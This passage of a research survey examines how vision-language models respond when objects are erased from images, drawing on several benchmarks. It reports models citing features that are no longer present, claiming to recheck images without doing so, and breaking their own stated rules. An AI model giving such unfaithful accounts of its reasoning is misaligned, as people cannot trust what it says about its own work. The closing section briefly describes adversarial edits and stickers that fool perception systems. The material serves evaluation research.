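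*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat indirect evidence. It gave 12 VLMs pairs of pictures and asked what had changed. Each pair in the main test differed in two to five ways, including objects removed with LaMa, changed colours and changed positions. The models reported only 21–50% of the removals. GPT-4o reported 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, though Gemini reported 59% of the colour changes. When a model did report a removal, it was right more than 90% of the time, so most of the errors on removals were omissions.

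Lv and colleagues also scored how well each model's written reasoning matched the actual differences, and the results ranged from 23% to 58%. In some cases, the model attended to the correct region but described the wrong attribute. The old-photo explanation may be a similar failure, in which the model receives the relevant part of the picture but writes something else.

However, comparing two pictures is a different task from explaining an answer about one. In the attack of Yeh and colleagues, the model is never given the original picture, so it only has to describe what remains and doesn't need to detect that anything is missing. The models that Lv and colleagues tested also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

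## When the answer should change and does not

A model can also fail by keeping its answer when the evidence for it is gone. Agarwal and colleagues found in 2020 that most answers to counting questions did not fall by one after a counted object was removed. Later tests use an easier question, whether the erased thing is in the picture, and even models from 2026 often answer that it is. The main suspected cause is that models rely on what they expect to be in a scene. A bicycle makes a handlebar likely, so a model can answer that there is one without relying on the pixels where it should be.

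### Asking about an erased object

The BEAF benchmark of Moon and colleagues pairs 500 COCO photographs with 1,727 edited copies, each with all objects of one kind removed. Every question has the form "Is there an X in this image?", where X is the removed object, another object that remains, or something that was never in the photograph. The benchmark has 26,118 image-question pairs.

Four measures describe how the answers change. Suppose again that an editor has erased the dog from the park photograph and left the bench.

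| Question | Before → after | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | "yes" → "no" | True understanding (TU) |
| Is there a dog? | "no" → "yes" | Ignorance (IG) |
| Is there a dog? | "yes" → "yes", or "no" → "no" | Stubbornness (SB) |
| Is there a bench? | "yes" → "no", or "no" → "yes" | Indecision (ID) |

True understanding (TU), ignorance (IG) and stubbornness (SB) measure responses to covariant edits. They are shares of all questions about erased objects, so they add up to 100%. Indecision (ID) measures flips under invariant edits, as the percentage of questions about everything else for which the answer changed. Moon and colleagues also split stubbornness by answer, because a stubborn "yes" means the model reports an object that is no longer there, while a stubborn "no" means it missed the object in the original.

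| Model | TU | Stubborn "yes" | Stubborn "no" | ID | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 13B | 24.3% | 72.0% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 74.9% |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 11.1% | 84.4% | 4.2% | 6.1% | 71.5% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 7B | 32.6% | 61.3% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 79.7% |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 33.5% | 51.3% | 14.6% | 5.2% | 82.0% |
| Shikra 7B | 52.7% | 31.2% | 15.7% | 5.7% | 84.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 7B | 24.6% | 72.1% | 3.3% | 7.0% | 69.1% |

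The models still answered "yes" in 31–84% of cases when asked whether an erased object was present, while their answers about other objects changed in only 5–7% of cases (the ID). The two rates should be read together, because a model that always answered "yes" would have an ID of zero without perceiving anything reliably.

Erasing an object changed Shikra's answers about that object 53% of the time (TU plus IG) and its answers about other things 6% of the time (ID), so its answers depended heavily on whether the object in question was there. For the larger InstructBLIP, the rates were 11% and 6%, so erasing an object changed its answers about that object less than twice as often as its answers about other things. This does not show in its overall accuracy of 71.5%, because few of the 26,118 pairs ask about an erased object.

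The models' general tendency to say "yes" explains only part of their failure to change their answers. Assuming one question about the erased object per edited picture, the published precision and "yes" rates imply that the larger LLaVA said "yes" about 30% of the time when asked about absent objects that had not been erased. For erased objects, it said "yes" 72% of the time. For all six models, the rate for erased objects was roughly two to four times the estimated rate for other absent objects.

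Erased objects differ from other absent objects because they belonged in the scene and the edit may have left traces of them. Moon and colleagues repaired visible remnants by hand, so the scene is the more likely cause of unchanged answers, but their figures do not show how much each factor contributes.

### One essential part missing

Luo and colleagues built MissingBench-Verified by erasing parts that an object needs to work, such as the spout of a kettle or the vertical stabiliser of an aircraft. This creates a sharper conflict than removing a vase from a living room, which still looks ordinary without it. The 452 edited pictures come from 175 photographs and cover 387 part names.

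In October 2026, they asked nine current models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. Each request contained one picture, so no model could compare the original with the edited version. The correct answer is "not visible" for an edited picture and either of the other two for an original. The last three columns of the table show the results when the models also received a report that a detector had not found the part.

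| Model | Originals correct | Absence noticed | With report before question | With report after answer | Errors that survived the later report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 84.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 63.7% | 68.6% |
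| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 52.4% | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 56.9% | 61.9% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 55.5% | 75.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 59.7% | 70.5% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 47.1% | 57.7% | 73.7% |
| Human annotators | 100.0% | 97.6% | – | – | – |

The models noticed that something was missing in 40–70% of edited pictures, and no model's rate changed by more than 4 points in a second run. The human figure is somewhat favourable, because the team used the same annotators' answers to decide which edits to redo. It still shows that people can see what is missing, and they took an average of 4.3 seconds per picture.

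The wrong answers were often confident. Every model chose "clearly visible" for an erased part more often than "hard to see". MiMo v2.6 Pro chose "clearly visible" in 57% of edited pictures and "hard to see" in 3%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 was almost evenly split (23.5% and 22.3%).

Correct answers on the originals can't show whether a model that missed an absence had ever perceived the part, although Luo and colleagues treat them as a control that establishes that it can. A model that assumed every bicycle had a handlebar would get all the originals right without looking for one. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, make the same point about counting, where the usual number is also the correct answer for an ordinary picture. The originals do rule out a different problem, which is that the wording pushes models towards "not visible".

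The models also tend to fail on the same pictures. All nine missed the absence in 73 items, and all nine noticed it in 72. If the models had failed independently at the rates in the table, each group would contain about one item. The three models in *Towards Causal VQA*, by contrast, mostly flipped on different pictures, as they would if the errors were specific to each model. A common expectation that objects have their usual parts would produce shared failures, since every developer's training data contains bicycles with handlebars. Small or inconspicuous parts could also produce shared failures, and the published results do not break the 73 items down by size.

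### Telling the model that the part is missing

The detector report is a fixed text stating that the part was not detected, with a confidence of 0.03. The average rate of noticed absences rose from 50.6% to 57.7% when the report came before the question, and to 66.1% when it came after the model had answered. The later report helped every model more than the earlier one did. The later request also quotes the model's first answer and asks the model to reconsider, so a second look may account for some of the difference.

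In Luo and colleagues' experiment, 44–85% of the wrong answers stayed wrong after the model was given a detector's true report that the part was missing. A model that did correct its answer may have checked the picture again or simply deferred to the detector. Giving the same report with the original pictures, where it would be false, would distinguish the two explanations, but Luo and colleagues gave it only with the edited ones.

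A real detector would seldom give such a helpful report. Luo and colleagues ran three detectors that look for whatever a text prompt names. The best, OWLv2, at its default setting still reported the erased part in 74% of edited pictures, compared with 86% of originals. Another, Grounding DINO, reported it in 89% of edited pictures and 90% of originals.

Naming a part in the question might itself suggest that the part is there. To test this, Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, using a slightly larger set of 464 pairs. The erased part appeared in 20% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's lists and 49% of MiMo v2.6 Pro's. Models also leave out parts that are present, so the score subtracts those omissions:

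corrected detection = share of edited pictures whose list lacks the part − share of originals whose list lacks it

For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this is 80.2% − 13.6%, or 66.6%. The five scores ranged from 40% to 67%, and the models' order was the same as with the original question, so the question's wording is not the main cause.

### Inside one open model

If a model reports a handlebar that isn't there, either its internal representation doesn't encode the absence, or it does and the model fails to use that information. Luo and colleagues investigated which was the case in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that detected only 29.4% of the absences.

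A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state, could tell edited pictures from originals. It read the state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen edited picture above a randomly chosen original, was 0.87 at the first of the model's 36 layers and 0.89–0.94 at every later one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probability that the model gave to "not visible", when it had to answer without reasoning first, separated the pictures less well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

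The probe may be detecting a slight difference in sharpness, so its success does not establish that the model registers the absence and then ignores it, though it seems to. The probe learned to separate edited from unedited pictures, and the generative editor often changed the resolution. A difference in sharpness would also explain why the probe works so well at the first layer. In a further check, a probe that read only image tokens far from the missing part scored 0.734, and one that read the tokens at the part's location scored 0.727. A probe that detected the absence should do better at the part's location, although distant tokens could carry some information about the missing part because image patches exchange information inside the encoder.

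A fairer comparison would erase the essential part from one set of pictures and, as a control, a patch of background from the other.

Luo and colleagues also changed the model's internal state directly. They took the average difference between its states for edited and original pictures and added it at layer 27 while the model reasoned about held-out pictures. At a moderate strength, this raised the rate of noticed absences from 27.9% to 45.8%, but also raised the rate of false reports of absence on originals from 2.8% to 7.8%. At double that strength, the two rates reached 65.2% and 21.8%.

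The intervention may have made the model more likely to answer "not visible" without improving its use of the evidence. A prompt telling the model that it was "a careful visual inspector" and asking it to think step by step had nearly the same effect as the moderate version of the intervention, with rates of 45.6% for noticed absences and 7.5% for false ones. Adding the probe's own direction at layer 27 did not improve the reasoned answers, which weakens the case that the probe had found the signal the model was failing to use.

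Unedited photographs provide better evidence of information that models encode but don't use, because they contain no traces of editing for a probe to detect. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied questions about an object's colour, material or shape. For a red traffic light, they take the model's vectors for the image patches inside the light's bounding box and convert each vector into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary. The evidence counts as encoded if "red" tends to rank above the other colours across the layers. By this test, the evidence was encoded in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

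A probe can also be right by luck, so Veikherman and colleagues calculated a lower bound from versions of the pictures in which the evidence was harder to see:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − P(probe finds nothing) / P(probe finds nothing when the evidence is obscured)

Both probabilities refer to questions that the model got wrong. The bound assumes that the probe fails to find the evidence at least as often when it is missing from the model's state as when it is only obscured in the picture. The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in three models, in which the middle layers often contain the relevant evidence but the last layers tend to favour a learned expectation.

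These results make it plausible that Qwen3-VL-8B also fails to use evidence of a missing part, but they do not establish it. A red light gives the model something visible to encode, whereas removing a handlebar leaves only the background.

### Familiar objects with unfamiliar counts

Counting questions make it easier to detect when a model answers from expectation, because the expected wrong answer is a particular number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one element in pictures of well-known things and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The pictures include five-legged pumas, shoes with an extra stripe in the logo, and chessboards with one piece missing from the starting position. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly.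 On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers were the number that would normally be right.

The background contributed heavily to this. When Vo and colleagues removed it, the expected answer fell from 76% of responses to 35%, and accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Other wrong numbers rose from about 7% of answers to 27%. Only about half of the answers that moved away from the expected number became correct, so the models evidently had trouble counting as well.

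An experiment with o4-mini separates the two problems more clearly. The model initially gave the usual number of legs for 97% of the altered animals. Vo and colleagues then showed it labelled examples and added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number in only 13% of its answers, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 61%.

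Vo and colleagues also trained probes, using features from the image encoder of a small LLaVA model. One probe told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy, while the full model was at chance and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged ones. The five-legged pictures were probably made by editing four-legged ones, so this probe, like the one for Qwen3-VL-8B, may have detected traces of the edit. A second test avoids that problem by using drawings of four or five rectangles, on which the probe reached 99% accuracy and the full model 66%. These drawings show no familiar animal, so some of the gap between probe and model must come from the model's generally poor use of its visual features.

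Newer models do better on such pictures, though they are still far behind people. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of generated pictures. The models' average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary pictures to 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of the errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. *CDH-Bench* (2026), which also covers attributes and relations between objects, likewise finds that errors tend towards the commonsense answer.

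In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani and colleagues found the usual number in 64–67% of answers when the edit had removed parts, as with a three-legged dog, but in only 22–36% when it had added parts. A missing leg leaves only background, whereas a fifth leg gives the model something to detect that conflicts with its expectation.

Replacing the animal's name in the question with "animal" made almost no difference, so the expectation must come mainly from recognising the animal in the picture. Attempts to weaken this expectation helped only a little. Blurring everything except the counted parts and warning the model that some pictures were altered each raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. Strengthening the model's attention to the counted parts added 3.3 points, even though Alzahrani and colleagues chose the best of 12 settings for each model. If the models had encoded the right count and merely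 attended to it too little, strengthening attention should have recovered more of the 42-point gap. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that deeper layers attend to the right region even when the answer is wrong.

Showing models a closer view of the altered area doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested crops and enlargements of that area, which helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on several open models or made them worse. The prompts first reminded the model of what is normally true, so the questions were a stress test.

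### Removing the subject of the question

*KOALA* (Carragher, Rao and colleagues, 2025), also published as SegSub, compared removal with changes of colour and shape in photographs from existing VQA datasets. When the relevant object had a new colour or shape, models gave the old answer about 20% of the time. When the object was gone, no model got more than 30% of the questions right without extra training.

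The two figures suggest the same asymmetry as in *CounterCount*, since an erased horse, unlike a repainted one, leaves nothing to see. However, the scoring differs. After a removal, Carragher and colleagues accept only a response that says the question can't be answered from the picture, so a sensible "no" to a yes/no question could count as an error. When two people checked a sample of the colour and shape changes, the new answer matched the picture in only 76% of cases, so some of the "old" answers may have been right.

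Carragher and colleagues erased a baseball bat from two photographs and asked ChatGPT what the person was holding. It answered that no object was clearly visible when the person was a child in a field, but said that a player in uniform in a full stadium was holding a baseball bat. Across the larger set, models did worse when GPT-4o-mini rated the rest of the picture as offering more clues to the missing object.

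### How expectation causes both kinds of error

A model's expectations can also make it change an answer that should stay the same. In one BEAF photograph, Shikra correctly reported a book, but it missed the book after Moon and colleagues erased the couch, although the book was still there. In another photograph, erasing a vase or a book corrected most of Shikra's wrong answers about other objects.

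A simple model of the decision shows how one mechanism can produce both errors. Suppose that a system answers "yes" to "Is there an X?" whenever

c + v > 0

where c is the support for X from the rest of the scene and v is the support from the place where X is or should be. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Edit and question | c before → after | v before → after | Total | Answer |
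|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the bat from the stadium: "Is there a bat?" | 2 → 2 | 1 → −1 | 3 → 1 | "yes" → "yes" (stubborn) |
| Erase the bat from the field: "Is there a bat?" | 0 → 0 | 1 → −1 | 1 → −1 | "yes" → "no" (correct) |
| Erase the couch: "Is there a book?" | 1 → −1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → −0.5 | "yes" → "no" (wrong flip) |

In the stadium image, the system gives more weight to the uniform, pose and crowd than to the empty hands. In the living room image, the couch provided much of the evidence for a small, indistinct book, so removing the couch changes the answer. The system relies heavily on context in both cases, so it wrongly keeps its answer when the edit leaves the context in place and wrongly changes it when the edit removes the context.

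This would also explain why stubborn answers are so much more common than flips in BEAF. Erasing one object leaves most of the scene in place, which is enough for a model to keep expecting that object. The same edit removes little of the support for answers about other objects, so those answers rarely change. Removing the whole background takes away far more context, and in the experiment by Vo and colleagues it more than halved the rate of expected answers.

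*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that making a model rely less on context has a drawback, because the expectation that causes errors on altered pictures also supports correct answers on ordinary ones. Under the strongest intervention, Qwen3-VL-8B detected more than twice as many missing parts but also reported more than a fifth of the intact ones as missing.

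## Editing the evidence a model cites for its answer

A model may report a handlebar that is missing from the image and also cite it as a reason for its answer. Yeh and colleagues erased objects that people had cited, so the model they tested may never have relied on those objects. In Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing (EDCT), Ding and colleagues instead alter a feature that the model itself cited, ask the question again, and check whether the new answer and explanation fit the altered picture. Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, where 1 means that every response fitted. These scores are hard to interpret, because a model that still cites a feature after it has gone may be misreporting its reasons or may not have perceived the change.

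### The test step by step

1. The program asks the model the question and then, in the same conversation, asks for its reasons.
2. A language model lists up to two visual features that the explanation gives as support, starting with the most important.
3. The language model writes an instruction to change one feature and keep the rest of the scene, and an image editor carries it out.
4. The program checks that the picture changed mainly in the right place, and drops the edit if a second attempt also fails.
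5. The tested model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains its answer. Nothing in the prompt mentions the edit.
6. The language model from step 2 acts as judge and marks the answer and the explanation separately.

If the explanation cites two features, the program applies the second edit on top of the first and questions the model after each.

In one published example, the model gave a racket's stringed hitting surface as the reason for its answer. The editor replaced the strings with a solid surface like a paddle's. The model gave the same answer and again cited the strings, so both its answer and its explanation conflicted with the edited picture.

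Most of these edits replace a feature instead of erasing it, because the language model is instructed to alter an attribute where it can. The edited image therefore usually contains something that contradicts the original reason. In *CounterCount*, models gave the usual number more often when an edit removed a part than when it added one, so a version of EDCT that only removed things might reveal more failures.

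### When the old answer is still right

People and models often have several good reasons for one answer, so removing one reason need not change the answer. Suppose a model identifies a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and an editor removes the headlights. The tyres and windscreen are still enough to show that the object is a car. In an earlier version of the test, the model's output was expected to change after every edit. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, reasoned that altering a decisive feature must have a predictable effect.

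The 2026 version therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it. The explanation must stop citing the headlights, but it can fall back on the tyres. Answer consistency (AC) and explanation faithfulness (EF) are each 1 or 0, and the score for an edit is their product:

CCS = AC × EF

CCS stands for counterfactual consistency score, and a model's result is the average over its edits.

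| Edit and response | AC | EF | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights removed: "a car", because of the tyres and windscreen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Headlights removed: "a car", because of the headlights | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strings replaced: same answer, because of the strings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This change makes the test fairer, but passing it is now weaker evidence of what the answer depended on. A model that recognises cars only from the road beneath them, then lists whatever car parts are visible, would pass the headlights test even though neither the headlights nor the tyres had affected its answer. EF measures whether an explanation is true of the edited picture, which is a weaker requirement than faithfully reporting the evidence behind the answer.

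Ding and colleagues accept this limit, treating a failure as behavioural evidence of unfaithfulness and a pass as showing only that the test found no inconsistency. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) argues more generally that tests of text-only models can show only that a model is consistent with itself, because they compare outputs, and a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal routes that happen to agree. Several of these tests gave different results when run on the same 11 language models and five tasks, so a model's result on any one of them is a poor guide to its faithfulness in general.

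### Results for six models

Ding and colleagues chose 300 image-question pairs by hand: 160 from OK-VQA, whose questions about everyday photographs require outside knowledge; 80 from the driving dataset DriveLM; and 60 from 3DSRBench, which tests orientation and position in three dimensions. They favoured questions whose answers should be sensitive to edits, so the failure rates may not apply to ordinary questions.

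| Model | AC after one edit | EF after one edit | CCS, all edits | CCS, spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.6V (106B) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Every model scored 5 to 16 points lower on explanations than on answers. The gap comes from cases where the model gave an acceptable answer to the edited picture but supported it with something no longer there. The combined score was close to the explanation score for every model, so an acceptable explanation nearly always came with an acceptable answer. The judge's instructions make this pattern more likely, because the judge has to decide whether the new explanation justifies the new answer.

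Pixtral-12B dates from 2024 and the other five models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Spatial questions gave the lowest score for every model, but this result is the least certain. With only 60 questions, the 95% interval for Gemma3-27B runs from 0.12 to 0.34. The edits are probably also harder to make, since recolouring a car is easier than turning it to face the other way. The automatic check measures only how much of the picture changed and where, so a car turned only halfway could pass, and a model that described it correctly could then lose the point.

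### How far the score depends on the judge

The judge would not detect such a mistake because it receives only text: the original answer and explanation, the editing instructions, and the new answer and explanation. It cannot check whether the editor followed the instructions, and it has no information about other evidence in the scene unless one of the explanations mentions it.

Even so, the judge's marks mostly agree with those of people who saw the pictures. Two annotators examined 128 edits from the Gemini 2.5 Flash run, and both could score 100 of them. They agreed with each other on 88, and the judge gave the same mark on 83 of those. That is 94% of the cases where the annotators agreed and 83% of all the cases both could score. The 83% is the better guide to a typical item because it includes the cases that divided the annotators. About 60% of responses pass, so two people marking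 at random at that rate would agree about half the time, and both figures are well above that.

The annotators scored only edits they considered valid, whereas the benchmark scores every edit that passes the automatic check. The check agreed with the two annotators about validity 89.8% and 95.3% of the time, so faulty edits that passed it made up at most about 10% and 5% of the sample, respectively, by their judgments. That could not explain a failure rate of 40%, but it could distort the spatial results if the faulty edits were concentrated there.

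Changing the judge affects the score more than changing the editor does. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.60 or 0.61, depending on the editor. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it scored 0.54 or 0.53. The judge also extracts the features and writes the editing instructions, so the lower scores with GPT-5.2 may come from stricter grading or from harder edits.

In the 2025 version, which used 120 OK-VQA questions, changing the judge had a larger effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.67 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 0.56 with Qwen3-235B. The best of the other four models scored 0.56, so Gemini's lead was about as large as the difference between the two judges. A judge from the same developer may have given higher scores, but Ding and colleagues changed the judge only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the published scores can't confirm this.

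Five runs of the whole 2026 test on Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.036, so two equally consistent models could easily differ by 0.05 in single runs. The 0.16 gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but neighbouring models are too close to rank.

### Failing to perceive the edit

The model may have detected the racket's solid surface and written "strings" anyway, or it may have missed the change because it relied on a prior expectation that rackets have strings, as the models in Luo and colleagues' experiment did with bicycles and handlebars. In the second case, the model's explanation is wrong about the picture but could still accurately report the basis for its answer. Ding and colleagues suggest that the model was misunderstanding the image or relying on prior expectations, which leaves both possibilities open. Asking the model separately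 whether the racket has strings would help distinguish them.

To build questions of this kind for *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from two existing benchmarks and had strong models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reason through them and mark each visual cue they used. A model then proposed a small covariant edit, one that would make a different option correct, and the image editor GPT-image-1 carried it out. After human review, 664 pairs of original and edited pictures remained. Every tested model receives the same edits, whatever cues it cites, so *VFaith* tests whether a model responds to important evidence but not whether its own explanation was true.

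All 17 models were less accurate on the edited pictures.

| Model | Original pictures | Edited pictures | Repeat ratio | Perception questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.0% | 82.8% | 86% | 42% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 85.4% | 78.5% | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 75.6% | 87% | 36% |
| InternVL3-78B | 78.3% | 60.4% | 81% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.6% | 72.9% | 73% | 37% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 67.3% | 66.6% | 77% | 37% |

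The repeat ratio is the share of questions for which a model kept its original answer, among those it answered correctly for the original picture and wrongly for the edited one. With four options, a model that picked a wrong answer at random would repeat its original answer about a third of the time. The models' ratios of 69–88% therefore suggest that most of these errors came from a failure to respond to the edit.

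The repeat ratio also sets a minimum on how many correct answers a model lost, which the change in accuracy can understate. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost less than one point of accuracy, and Yu and colleagues describe it as the most resistant to the edits. But its repeat ratio of 76.79% is only possible if at least 56 of its correct answers became wrong (43 repeats out of 56), about one in eight of the 447 it had originally. It had 442 correct answers after the edits, so it must also have gained at least 51. The losses and gains nearly cancelled, as opposite flips did in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

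Some of the repeated answers may be defensible. One question asks why the front of a train looks dirty, and the original answer is that nobody has washed it for some time. The edit adds streaks of water and darkens patches of the gravel, and the expected answer changes to the train having been caught in a rainstorm. A wet train may also be unwashed, so a model could see the streaks and still keep its answer.

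The 91 perception questions show an edited picture with four statements about it and ask the model to select every true one. The best model got 51% right, and Yu and colleagues interpret the scores as poor perception of the altered cues. But the format is demanding, since a model that judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all four right in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴), about Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. In one published item, the edit had switched off two lamps, and the false statement describes them as "opening on either side", which a model could easily misread as describing their position. Misperception probably causes some of the failures, but the scores don't show how many.

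### Describing what differs between two pictures

*SPD-Faith Bench*, discussed earlier because models often missed removed objects in it, shows the model both versions of an image at once. Lv and colleagues made 2,000 image pairs with one difference and 1,000 with several.

For the single-difference pairs, the models were asked in separate prompts whether the two pictures were the same and whether they were different. A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" both times. GPT-4o did so on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 16.5% and 37.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate fell from 23.0% to 12.2%, but only because it missed the difference in 90% of the hard pairs and called the pictures the same.

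For image pairs with several differences, the model first states how many there are. The next prompt repeats that number as a fact and asks the model to find the differences. GPT-4o then judges whether each difference the model describes is real. GLM-4.5V did best, but only 58.3% of its descriptions were correct, compared with its score of 92.5% on the earlier count. Lv and colleagues call this combination of high detection and low faithfulness "seeing but lying".

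The count is weak evidence of seeing, though. If a pair has m differences and the model reports n, its score is

max(0, 1 − |n − m| / m)

so a near miss earns most of the credit. About 19% of the pairs have two differences, 28% have three, and the rest have four or five. A model that answered "three" every time without looking would score between 69% and 77%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.7% and GPT-4o 82.0%. A high count with wrong descriptions can therefore mean that the model guessed the number and, when the next prompt confirmed it, invented differences to match. That is still a fault in the explanation, but it doesn't require the model to have seen one thing and written another.

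Lv and colleagues also tried to correct the problem in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by strengthening its attention to the image and making two other adjustments during text generation. The share of correct descriptions rose only from 29.5% to 33.7%.

### Rules and checks that models do not follow

Better evidence of a gap between perception and explanation comes from a study that measured perception directly. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked models what share of an object's pixels must be a certain colour before the object counts as that colour. The researchers then showed them line drawings with anything from none to all of the object coloured in. A model that states a threshold of 50% should call an apple white if only 30% of it is red.

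GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a typical colour. When asked directly, it accurately estimated what share of the object was coloured, so poor perception doesn't explain the violations. Unlike people, all five models followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for plain shapes with no usual colour. When the amount of visible colour was matched, the gap was 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 to 32 points for the others.

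Nemitz and colleagues also conclude that people follow their stated rules, but they judge this by thresholds inferred from people's answers, a more lenient standard than the thresholds people stated. People who stated their rule before seeing the drawings set a threshold of about 60% on average, yet began to name the colour at about 33%. By their stated thresholds, they complied only about 30% of the time on half-coloured drawings. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate coloured areas. The contrast between apples and shapes is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on which thresholds are used.

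A model's statements about rechecking an image can also be false. Reasoning models often write that they will look at the picture again, and *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements have any effect. The researchers let a model reason about an edited picture, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and swapped in the original before the model continued. The two pictures had the same resolution but different correct answers. Across 800 pairs, the accuracy of the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 88.8% on the originals to 34.1% after the swap. Editing flaws can't have directly caused the drop, since the final picture was unedited.

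Accuracy recovered to 85.4% when the user asked the model in a new turn to look again. The model could therefore perceive the new picture even with its old reasoning in context, but the sentence about checking did not make it do so. Such a sentence is poor evidence that a model has checked anything, although relying on earlier reasoning is sensible because pictures do not normally change in the middle of an answer.

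### Asking the model to predict its own answer

EDCT needs a judge because it compares free-form explanations. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, avoid the need for a judge by having the model predict its answer under a different input. They define behavioural faithfulness as agreement between a model's account of what it depends on and its behaviour when the researcher makes the corresponding change. For example, a model receives one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. It names the film's genres and predicts which genres it would name if it also had the poster. The researchers then supply both inputs, and a program compares the predicted and actual answers.

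The experiment covered ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. On the film task, adding the missing input changed the answer for a median of 70% of films, while the median rate of predicted changes was below 10% on every task. The design widens this gap in two ways. Adding or dropping a single genre counts as a change, and models were told in the prompt that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that remark for two of the models raised their median predicted rate on the film task from 10% to 32%. Across four alternative wordings, the actual rate still exceeded the predicted one in 52 of 64 comparisons.

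The same design would suit object removal. Before erasing the dog from the park photograph, a researcher could ask the model what it would answer without the dog, then make the edit and compare the answers. A model that recognised cars only from the road, but described the headlights as essential, would pass EDCT by citing the tyres instead. It would fail this test because it would wrongly predict that removing the headlights would change its answer.

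## Object removal as an attack on deployed systems

Researchers edit pictures to learn how models work, but an attacker could make the same edits to deceive a system in use. Suppose a roadside camera warns drivers of pedestrians, and someone erases the only pedestrian from the video before the model receives it. The model reports a clear road, which is dangerous but correct for the edited video. The edit is covariant for the question "Is there a pedestrian?" because it changes the right answer to "no". A more accurate model would give the same answer, so the defence is to check that the video is authentic.

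Other attacks do cause the model to make mistakes. Stickers can stop a car from detecting a sign that people can still read, and a pixel-level perturbation can hide an object from the model while it is still in the picture. A digital signature added by the camera would expose only some of these attacks.

| Attack | Access needed | Is the model wrong about its input? | Would a signature expose it? |
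|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a pedestrian from the video | The video stream or the computer that processes it | No | Yes, if the edit comes after signing |
| Take down a real stop sign | The sign | No | No |
| Put stickers on the sign | The sign, and a similar model for designing the stickers | Yes | No |
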